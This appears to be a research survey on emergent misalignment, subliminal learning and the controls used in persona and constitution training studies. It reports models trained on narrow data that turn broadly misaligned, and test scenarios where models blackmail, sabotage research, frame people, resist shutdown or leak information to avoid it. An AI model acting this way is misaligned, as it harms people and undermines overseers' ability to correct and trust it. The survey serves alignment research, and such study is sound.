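Suppose a nineteenth-century speaker would give an archaic name half the time and a modern assistant would give one 1 time in 100. Each example with an archaic name then favors the nineteenth-century speaker by 50 to 1, and ten independent examples favor it by about $10^{17}$ to 1. 208 such examples would outweigh even a very strong initial preference for the modern assistant.

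However, the data fit a third hypothesis equally well, that the assistant is old-fashioned only when it talks about birds. No number of bird examples can separate this from $H_{19}$, because both predict the same answers about birds. Which behavior the model learns depends on the prior, meaning how readily training produces each one. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior favors the broad persona because GPT-4.1 was trained on the work of many nineteenth-century writers and probably none who were old-fashioned only about birds. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, in which narrow misbehavior required larger weight changes than broad misbehavior to fit the data equally well. They present this as an after-the-fact explanation and doubt that a general predictive theory will be easy to find.

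### Insecure code and its two controls

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without telling the user. The trained model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to their test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

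They made two control datasets, each of which changes one side of the conversation:

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's reply | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | ordinary coding task | insecure code | yes |
| Secure code | the same coding tasks | secure code | no |
| Teaching | asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | the same insecure code | no |

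The secure-code control shows that training on code does not by itself make the model misaligned. But the secure and insecure datasets contain different replies, which could also differ in style, source or some model-specific signal.

The teaching control removes that possibility. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which reused all three datasets, confirms that the assistant's replies in the teaching set are the same as those in the insecure set. Any faint clue or model-specific signal in the replies is therefore present in both arms, and a difference in authorship cannot explain why only one arm became misaligned in the standard tests. The explanation has to involve the request, which changes what the reply implies. Insecure code is helpful to a teacher who asked for it, but not when it is slipped into a customer's program.

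A hidden signal's effect can depend on the prompt, as it did for some student models trained on number sequences. A signal in the insecure code might therefore affect the teaching arm only when a request mentions teaching. The teaching control alone does not rule this out, but the insecure code has also made unrelated models misaligned, which a signal specific to one model would be unlikely to do.

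Later tests found some misalignment in models trained on the teaching set. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code almost never did. For GPT-4o models trained on the teaching set, the rate was only 0.3%. Changing the request had prevented most of the broad misalignment, but GPT-4.1 still showed some in conversations that resembled the training data.

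A fixed system prompt can have a similar effect. Tan and colleagues left the insecure code unchanged but added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, which reduced misalignment when they tested the model without that line. In a follow-up, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could still bring the misalignment back.

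### Slanted economics

The bird names look odd and the insecure code is harmful, so a cautious developer might reject both datasets. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data that would be harder to reject. They wrote 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers were in dry academic prose, made factually defensible claims, and passed content moderation. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

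A judge model scored the political lean of the answers to questions on other subjects. For a prompt $p$, the shift is

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}(p, \text{fine-tuned model}) - \bar{s}(p, \text{original model}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over repeated answers and negative values mean a move to the right. Across ten political subjects outside economics, the average shift was −0.19 for the right-leaning model and +0.17 for the left-leaning one. The models also moved on everyday subjects such as vacation plans and food. They barely moved on neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge model gave the same pattern.

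Some answers went far beyond anything in the training data. When the researchers asked each model open questions about its views on particular groups of people, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original model never did.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning model's score for extreme right-wing content rose from 0.09 to 0.28, and its score for extreme left-wing content rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Many of the test prompts pushed the model toward extreme views, so training may have made it more willing to go along with such prompts, in addition to shifting its politics.

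Two of the comparisons changed the tone of the training answers while keeping their content the same. In one, the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant, keeping their structure as well, and the political shift became weaker. In the other, they wrote accurate answers about food safety in two tones, one plain and one like a wellness magazine. A model trained on the wellness version pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58. Both versions contained the same facts, so fact-checking would not have distinguished them.

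Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right of the original GPT-4.1. A researcher who treated the balanced arm as the neutral point would therefore underestimate the effect of the right-leaning data and overestimate that of the left-leaning data.

### Training data as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for all three results. A language model learns during its initial training to continue texts by many kinds of writers and characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, training on an example with input $x$ and output $y$ should make the assistant more like the sort of character who would say $y$ in response to $x$.

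The account explains the teaching control well, because security holes are evidence of malice or incompetence when nobody requested them, but of helpfulness when someone did. It also explains why training a model on descriptions of an assistant can change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had demonstrated this behavior.

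Marks and colleagues describe work in which researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a feature the model already used to represent such characters.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of training on different kinds of bad advice. They had a model answer questions about health, careers and cars under a system prompt that specified an evil character. Llama and Qwen models trained on these answers became clearly misaligned and kept their scores on a general knowledge test. Models trained on merely incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment, but their knowledge scores fell.

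The comparison between evil and incorrect answers is weaker support than it looks because it changes the implied character, the content and the source of the answers together. The evil answers contained more visible malice, and a specially prompted model wrote them. The teaching control is better evidence because it keeps the replies fixed.

### Evidence against a simple change of character

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far the original model's internal activations for each test prompt lay from the average for the training prompts, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get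 more evil answers. They averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from each model's best-performing layer. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation.

Models with a system prompt instructing them to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. If fine-tuning simply replaced the assistant with an evil character, the fine-tuned and prompted models should behave more alike.

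The format of the data mattered too. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and did the reverse with insecure code. Training on the code versions produced, on average, 52.5% less misalignment than training on the advice versions. The persona account does not obviously predict this, since bad advice in either format should suggest that whoever gave it has a bad character.

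Defenders of the account can reply that the model learns a character that appears only in some contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues interpret their own results this way, as "conditional personas". That would explain the effect of distance, but it also makes the account harder to test, because almost any pattern of behavior could fit unless defenders specify in advance where the character will appear.

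Other results don't suggest a recognizable character. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the right-leaning models also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. A conservative economist has no reason to do either, so an association between words is a better explanation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to favor teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their political opinions changed, but not in a clear partisan direction. They may have learned only to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

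The persona selection account therefore seems best supported as a partial explanation. It correctly predicts that the request and the tone matter even when the content is fixed, but it predicts much less reliably which behaviors will change or how far. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how completely it explains the behavior of AI assistants.

### Controls that train a persona of their own

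If the account is even partly right, researchers running a persona ablation cannot assume that a "behavior only" control contains no persona. Even if they remove every sentence in which the assistant describes itself, the remaining behavior still implies something about who would act that way.

In the worked example, 12 points of the improvement came from the unprompted teacher's answers. Nobody wrote a persona into those answers, but a patient, careful reply to a difficult request is evidence of a patient, careful assistant. This implied character could account for some of the 12 points, and the deletion control would imply it even more strongly.

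Many weak clues to a trait can make an explicit description of it almost redundant. Suppose a careful assistant is 1% more likely than an indifferent one to give each answer in a control set. If the answers are independent, 1,000 of them favor the careful assistant by $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000 to 1. Adding the sentence "I am careful" would then add little to what the model could learn from the answers.

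A small difference between the arms could therefore mean either that a model's character has no influence on its conduct, or that both arms trained the same character, one by description and example and the other by example alone. In the second case, the ablation would not detect the character's effect because it would be present in both arms.

The control can also imply a different character from the one intended. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must keep its system prompt secret. It can say that it doesn't know the prompt, or that it can't reveal it. Both replies keep the secret, so they would count as matched if only the assistant's decisions were checked. But the first is a lie, and on their account, training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. If a study used the first reply in its control arm and the second in its persona arm, researchers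 could credit the persona description with an improvement in honesty that came from the replies.

### How this differs from subliminal learning

Subliminal learning and narrow-to-broad generalization can both produce a model whose behavior seems unrelated to its training data, but they leave different evidence.

| Question | Subliminal learning | Narrow-to-broad generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reader find the cause? | usually not in number lists; sometimes in prose | yes, though the reader may not foresee its effect |
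| Does it cross base models? | weakly or not at all for number lists; more often for prose | often, but with varying strength |
| Does filtering help? | removing mentions of the trait often leaves much of the effect | yes, if the filter removes the responsible examples |

Finding the cause of a behavior by reading the training data is easier than predicting what behavior the data will cause. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behavior elsewhere. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviors each would cause. The participants were right in 63% of trials. Random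 guessing would be right in 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviors.

A frontier model was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. It chose the behavior the search had targeted in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. The search favored datasets with surprising effects, so people would probably do better on ordinary training data. Still, a reader's judgment is weak evidence that a difference between two arms is harmless.

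Visible causes often work across base models because different models have learned similar associations. Ye and colleagues designed their datasets using one small Qwen model, and 72% of the datasets also changed the behavior of all five other Qwen and Llama models tested. The share was 53% among the datasets whose effects were hardest for the automated judges to predict. Insecure code has caused misalignment in models from several developers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The economics data shifted Gemma-3 in the expected directions, but less than they shifted GPT-4.1.

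When a trait fails to transfer to another base model, that alone does not show that a model-specific signal carried it. In the experiments by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, the old bird names had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B, although they are plainly readable in the training data. A single model can also respond differently at different stages of its initial training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer.

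Filtering can work here because the visible examples cause the change in behavior, so removing all the insecure code would remove its effect. But it is hard to know what to remove, because no single bird name or economics answer looks dangerous, and a filter strict enough to catch them would have to discard the whole dataset.

Diluting the training data only partly removes these effects. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects. Dilution can also make an effect harder to detect with standard tests. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in those tests, but 22.3% of the time when instructed in a system prompt to answer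 in a code template.

The source of training text can affect a model's behavior even when the cause is visible in the text. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, using answers written by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B. When tested with the system prompt used in training, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. A signal specific to GPT-4.1 would not explain this, because the unrelated model's text had the larger effect. More likely, GPT-4.1 already assigned high probability to its own answers, so training on them changed it less. In a similar comparison, training on a model's own answers substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

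## What the evidence means for published persona and constitution studies

Researchers who train models on personas or constitutions have rarely tested their data for hidden traits, so nobody can conclude from the published results that a hidden trait affected the models. Readers can still judge how well each study's design guards against one. Most of these studies also have a more ordinary problem, because a teacher with a persona in its prompt writes visibly different examples.

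### Anthropic's three misbehavior rates

Kutasov and colleagues ran three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They reported that, averaged over the three tests, the model did so 22% of the time before any extra training, 15% after training on ordinary responses and 3% after training on specially instructed responses.

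Claude invented the training scenarios, which were built like the tests. For the 15% arm, a judge model selected about 10,000 responses in which the assistant declined to misbehave. For the 3% arm, the researchers added a single short paragraph of instructions to the system prompt and later deleted it.

That paragraph was a few sentences about values, not the constitution. The researchers tried several such paragraphs, covering values such as honesty, transparency and deference to humans, and the most effective one combined several of these values. The drop from 15% to 3% is therefore evidence of what a brief value prompt can do when given to a teacher, but not direct evidence about training on a constitution.

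The researchers call the plain responses "on-policy", which normally means that the model being trained wrote them. If so, the teacher and student were both Claude Sonnet 4 and differed only by the added paragraph. Model-specific signals pass most easily when the teacher and student are the same model.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples with admirable reasoning work better than examples that merely end in the right decision. The arms did differ in reasoning, but they also differed in how the assistant described itself. In a sample response from the instructed teacher, the assistant writes "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules". This closely follows the wording of the deleted paragraph, so part of the instruction stayed in the training text as a self-description. In the worked example's terms, the 12-point difference between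 the arms includes both the stated-persona effect and the teacher effect, and no arm separates them.

The number of examples does not explain the gap. When the researchers cut the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each and repeated some of the measurements, they got similar results. The choice of examples did matter, since selecting responses by a preference model's score instead of with the judge gave a worse result than 15%.

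The results still support a conclusion about how to produce training data. For this student and these tests, responses from a teacher with a value prompt worked better than responses from a teacher without one. The paper also reports a limit, which is that training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

### Where the constitution was in the teacher's context

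In another of Anthropic's datasets, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, and the teacher does have the constitution in its context. Claude first answered with part of the constitution in its system prompt. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in its context. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the misbehavior rate to around 1%, about as low as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios had.

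Without the rewriting step, the rate went back up to 19%, even though the unrewritten answers also came from a Claude model with part of the constitution in its prompt. If the prompt worked mainly by leaving a hidden signal in the text, those answers should have lowered the rate by more than 3 points. The rewriting more likely helped by changing the answers' visible content. But the constitution could also have influenced every word a second time during rewriting, so the comparison does not rule out a hidden contribution.

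Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In the experiment with stories alone, the baseline model went straight to ordinary chat training. That design cannot separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of training on more model-written text about AI. The researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

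### Identical fine-tuning after different documents

In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, two copies of the model were trained on different documents and then on the same statements of cheese preferences, which avoids the problem of mismatched examples at the second stage. The copy whose documents stressed affordability then favored affordable things in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

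Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the two models' weights after the documents, $D$ for the shared cheese data, and $f$ for the behavior that results from training. The experiment measures

$$f(\theta_A, D) - f(\theta_B, D).$$

If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ were the same, this difference would be zero apart from chance, whatever signals $D$ contained. The difference must therefore originate in the documents. The cheese data probably amplified it, because models trained on the documents without the cheese data showed the values less strongly.

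The question is therefore about the documents, which nobody claims match in content. Each model acquired the value that its own documents openly discussed, so a hidden signal is not needed to explain the result. But documents about a model's values can also contain examples of the model acting on those values, and the experiment does not show whether the student learned from the discussion or the examples.

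The same study has less complete controls for its results on misbehavior. Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut the misbehavior rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, cut it to 48% and 14% respectively, but those models also had less training in total. With enough fine-tuning examples, the rate in Qwen3-32B fell to almost zero without the documents.

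A comparison between three versions of the document describing the model's values is more tightly matched. All three versions contained the same five rules. One added explanations of the rules, and another added detailed subrules until it was equally long. The researchers used the same number of training tokens for each. They then looked for cases in which a model twisted its own safety rules to justify harm:

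| Version | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Length and quantity cannot explain the difference between the last two rows. But the training data generator worked from a different version of the source document for each arm, and the explanations may have helped it write better examples. The result supports putting explanations in the source document, but does not establish whether the student learned from the explanations themselves.

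### Fine-tuning data that no model wrote

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) removed the teacher from the fine-tuning stage. The models assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-allocation rules, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. A control model trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

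The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. A program generated these from templates and random numbers. No model wrote the answers, so they could not contain a teacher's hidden trait. In tests where the two motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had first trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had first trained on the profit documents.

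The researchers undid this by replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The charter-trained model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Two arms of a persona study could easily differ in 2% of their examples without anyone noticing, and in this setting a 2% difference was enough to outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change, because the charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally with and without the conflicting examples.

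The study also compares describing a behavior with demonstrating it more directly than most studies do. The researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested them on the other two. Compared with the unrelated text, the charter documents raised correct choices on those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers replaced every document that demonstrated the two clauses with an equal amount of text that only described them, the gain shrank in both models but did not disappear.

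Description had some effect by itself, and examples added to it. But most of the evidence comes from one training run per condition, and a rule about shipping crews is much simpler than a character trait. A model also wrote the replacement descriptions, although both versions of the documents came from the same kind of pipeline.

Later training can also weaken a persona's effect. Baines and colleagues measured the charter documents' effect on a Gemma 4 model with its written reasoning turned off. The effect was 34 points with fine-tuning on examples, but fell to 8 when they used reinforcement learning instead, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. A null result in a finished model may therefore mean that later training erased an effect that was present,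 and possibly large, when the persona training ended.

### A change of persona and writer together

In the first training stage of *Open Character Training*, the teacher that Maiya and colleagues gave the constitution was GLM 4.5 Air, while the student that wrote the rejected responses without it was a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. Preference training pushes the student along the difference between the two, which has two parts:

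$$\underbrace{(\text{GLM with constitution} - \text{GLM without})}_{\text{persona}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\text{GLM without} - \text{student without})}_{\text{writer}}.$$

The writer part includes everything that distinguishes GLM from a smaller model, such as its vocabulary, its formatting and the quality of its advice. Measuring it would require an arm in which GLM writes the preferred responses without a constitution, which the study lacks.

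The missing arm makes comparisons between a trained model and the original less secure than comparisons between personas. GLM wrote the preferred responses for all eleven personas, so its influence as the writer is roughly the same each time and largely cancels out when personas are compared. The reported differences between the "loving" persona and the one concerned with humanity's flourishing are therefore fairly secure.

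Maiya and colleagues examined whether different models converge on the same character. They ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model expressed them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training on the loving constitution and 0.87 after. The researchers attribute the convergence to character training, but some of it could also come from all three models imitating their teacher, GLM, which also judged which traits a response expressed.

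In the second stage, the researchers trained each student on its own reflections and conversations, partly because of the subliminal learning experiments by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers hoped this text would teach finer details of the character than the constitution contained.

The second stage made the character more persistent. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then continued the conversation. A classifier predicted the persona from the continuation. Adding the second stage raised the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

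Training on the reflections could make a model more committed to a character for several reasons. The reflections describe the character, but they also demonstrate its style, come from a model with nearly the same weights as the student, and add 12,000 transcripts of training. To separate these effects, researchers could have the same model write 12,000 transcripts about unrelated subjects, then remove any sign of the persona. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the reflections in future work.

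### Eleven personas without a neutral one

The eleven personas have been useful to other researchers because they share a pipeline. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports how each of the trained Qwen models scored on all eleven constitutions, using a rating system like the one for chess players. Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points and also changed its scores on the others. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original model on the malevolent constitution, more than the malevolent model's own gain of 115.

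GLM's general habits cannot explain that difference, since GLM taught both models. The result does show that a harmless-looking persona can be a poor control. A study that used a sarcastic persona as the neutral comparison for a kind one would exaggerate the benefit of kindness. Testing the persona in a prompt beforehand would not have helped, because the link between sarcasm and malevolence did not appear in models that only had the constitution in their prompts.

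In *Context Awareness*, the same eleven personas seemed to protect models from misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of seriously misaligned answers was 7.0% for a Qwen model with no character training and between 4.4% and 6.0% for the models with a persona, including the malevolent one. *Context Awareness* attributes the difference to character training, which supposedly teaches models to tell different kinds of message apart.

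Readers who commented on the study proposed a simpler explanation, that any earlier fine-tuning makes a model harder to change later. The comparison model had received no earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot rule this out. The commenters and researchers discussed several controls:

- a neutral constitution, with statements such as "I respond to questions when asked", put through the same pipeline
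- LoRA training on varied ordinary data, with the same setup, compute and number of steps
- a similar amount of standard training in being helpful and harmless

If ordinary data protected the model just as well, the result could be explained without any feature of character training. If the neutral constitution protected it but ordinary data did not, the cause would lie in the pipeline, which includes GLM's writing and the model's reflections. The values in the constitutions would explain some of the protection only if those constitutions protected the model more than the neutral one did. Even a neutral constitution may imply a character, since an assistant that always reads a message before responding sounds attentive.

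The existing results give some evidence against the simplest explanation. On Llama, the sarcastic persona lowered the average alignment score after harmful fine-tuning from 85.0 to 65.9. It went through the same pipeline as the personas that protected Llama, so the constitution's content must matter at least sometimes. The protection on Qwen was small, though. The malevolent persona's 6.0% is 72 of 1,200 answers, compared with 84 for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. The humorous persona's 4.4% is harder to dismiss as chance.

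*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a same-size control for a different comparison, between models trained on a historical character and models made misaligned by bad advice. Both kinds had the same base model, training settings and number of examples. In Llama, an internal measure of whether the model represents its claims as true rose by 0.44 after training on bad advice and by at most 0.17 after training on text in the character of Ada Lovelace. The amount of training therefore does not explain the difference. But the two datasets also differed in content and purpose, so the control does not isolate the effect of having a character.

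### A generic control that outperformed a persona

*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026) reports a small study from a weekend research event that tested whether a model reacts less to threats of shutdown or replacement if it is less attached to its persona. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on responses that expressed a detached attitude toward the assistant's role. A control copy trained on generic responses against self-preservation, without the detached persona, and did better than the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the teacher for the training data.

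The outcome was "susceptibility", or how far a threat moved the model's internal activations along a direction associated with attachment to the persona. Both kinds of training lowered it significantly across 43 threats, and the generic training lowered it more. Without the generic training as a control, the results would have looked like clear support for training a detached persona.

The result does not rule out an effect of the persona. The generic training was aimed directly at self-preservation, so it may have been a stronger intervention. The reported significance tests compare each trained model with the original, but do not compare the trained models with each other. Based on the published instructions, the training and test prompts also appear to come from the same collection, so the test would only measure responses to familiar threats. A change in activations also may not change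 what the model does when someone threatens to shut it down.

A model can improve at least as much on this measure without the persona, so an improvement over the untrained model is not evidence that the persona caused it.

### Two handbooks with one writer

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used a control that kept the writer, format and quantity of text nearly fixed. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution and another 18,000 based on a handbook about careful work, which contained no ethical values. Both sets consisted of advice conversations and stories about AI characters, and each contained about 45 million tokens. After filtering, the two sets had similar lengths and diversity.

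On each set, they trained small additions to four models: Qwen3.5-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. In Qwen, the constitution documents reduced several kinds of misbehavior and almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid shutdown. The effects in the other three models were smaller and more variable, but generally in the same direction.

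This is stronger evidence for constitution training than a comparison with an untrained model would be. The handbook arm also trained on 45 million tokens written by Claude Opus 5 and on advice and stories, so these alone cannot explain the benefit.

But training on the handbook also changed the models, making them easier to talk into harmful behavior and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja subtract the handbook's effect from the constitution's to build a stronger safeguard. The subtraction is sensible for that purpose, but as a measurement it can exaggerate the constitution's effect on an otherwise untouched model. If the constitution improved some score by 10 points and the handbook worsened it by 5, the difference would be 15. Graham and colleagues had a similar problem, because the balanced economics answers also shifted their model.

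The constitution arm also changed several things at once. Claude Opus 5 wrote the final responses with a section of the constitution in its prompt, and the others with a section of the handbook. The resulting text differed in its dilemmas, demonstrated conduct and stated principles. The study therefore supports training on material derived from a constitution, but it does not show whether the effect came from the stated principles or the demonstrated conduct.

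### Distant tests and unrelated models

Defenders of these studies can reply that a model-specific signal is unlikely to explain the results. Some of the effects are large and appear in tests that don't resemble the training data. Others appear when the student and teacher come from different model families, where signals like those in number lists have mostly failed to transfer.

The argument from large effects on distant tests is the weaker half of this reply, because subliminal learning can also transfer a trait strongly from one subject to an unrelated one. For example, student models learned to cheat at chess from number sequences.

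Improvement on tests far from the training data does not establish what caused it. In a Google DeepMind project, researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of desirable traits, had it answer difficult requests, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the answers without the description. Flash improved to varying degrees on tests unlike its training data. In one, it played a therapist whose simulated client tried to make it endorse delusions. In another, an auditor model pressured it over five turns. The comparison model had trained on none of these answers, so the traits, the stronger teacher's general quality and any hidden signal could all have contributed to the gains.

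The same project found that students pick up unintended habits. In an early version of the data, the assistant often asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the student learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" In a later version, many responses opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Removing those examples lowered the share of the student's responses that opened this way from 52% to 41% but hardly changed its score on the delusion test. So students trained in two arms of a study can learn different habits and still score alike on a test that doesn't measure those habits, and reading the examples one at a time may not reveal why the habits differ.

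Transfer between model families is much better evidence, but only some of the studies have it.

| Training data | Writer | Student | Different families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, test-like scenarios | probably Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | no |
| Google DeepMind, trait answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | no |
| Maiya and colleagues, preferred responses | GLM 4.5 Air | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | yes |
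| Maiya and colleagues, reflections | the partly trained student | the same model | no |
| *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama | yes |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Nemotron | yes |

The reply works best for Lowet and Kurzeja, whose students came from four families other than the teacher's, so a signal specific to Claude Opus 5 should have had little effect on any of them. The reply does not hold for studies with related teachers and students. Their designs cannot rule out that hidden signals contributed to the results, though this does not show that they did.

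A subtle signal could remain even across model families. Preference pairs that researchers selected for a hidden tendency have changed models unrelated to the one that scored them, so ordinary prose may contain patterns that many models respond to and readers miss. Such patterns have not been shown to produce effects as large as the near elimination of leaking in Qwen. The visible differences between an ethical text and a handbook on careful work are a simpler explanation for that result.

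Those visible differences are where the reply stops being useful. Divide the teacher effect $T$ into a visible part $V$, such as better reasons and a different tone, and a hidden part $H$. Comparing a persona-trained student with an unprompted control then measures

$$S + V + H,$$

where $S$ is the stated-persona effect. Transfer to unrelated models is a reason to think that $H$ is small. It gives no reason to think that $V$ is small, because other models can learn from visible examples too. In the worked example, setting $H$ to zero would leave the 4 points from the self-descriptions unchanged and assign the other 14 to better examples.

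## Testing whether two training sets match

Some tests need only the text, others need the weights of the student's base model, and the most demanding require training a student on each arm. Any of these tests can show that two arms differ, but none can show that the arms have the same effect, and the tests vary widely in which differences they miss.

The two arms are supposed to differ in the ingredient under study, so researchers have to remove it from both before testing. In the worked example, that ingredient is the self-descriptions. The deletion control then passes every test of the data, because the remaining text is identical in both arms. A pass therefore shows at best that the arms share the same background, which may still carry the persona's influence on the teacher.

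### Readers

The easiest test is to show people or language models samples from both arms and have them predict how the trained students will differ. Many outcomes look obvious in hindsight, so readers should commit to their predictions before anyone tests the students. Ye and colleagues built this rule into an automated judge. A model reads a dataset and lists the behaviors it predicts. In the next message, the researchers reveal the actual side effect, and the model rates how surprising it is from 0 to 1 without revising its list. If the list missed the effect, the model also reports whether it overlooked strong evidence in the dataset or the evidence was weak.

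For an ablation, readers should see training samples from each arm without knowing which arm is which. If several readers independently predict that one arm will produce a more apologetic assistant, the researchers know what to measure or remove.

Passing a test for matching content is much weaker evidence than failing one. Machine learning researchers did only moderately better than chance when they predicted the side effects of individual datasets. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task of predicting unintended behavior from a dataset and a base model before training. It reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators could effectively identify the signals responsible for that behavior.

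### A classifier trained to tell the arms apart

A classifier can detect regularities that no reader would notice. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Pool equal numbers of responses from both arms and label each with its arm.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the arm.
4. Measure its accuracy on the responses set aside.
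5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If both arms come from the same distribution, a classifier can beat 50% accuracy only by luck. Its accuracy on $n$ held-out responses is then approximately normal, with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$.

Suppose researchers hold out 1,000 responses and the classifier labels 540 of them correctly. If it were guessing, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/4000} \approx 0.016$, so 54% is about 2.5 standard deviations above chance. A guessing classifier would score this high only about 0.6% of the time, so the researchers should conclude that the arms differ. With 54 correct out of 100 held-out responses, a guessing classifier would do as well more than a fifth of the time.

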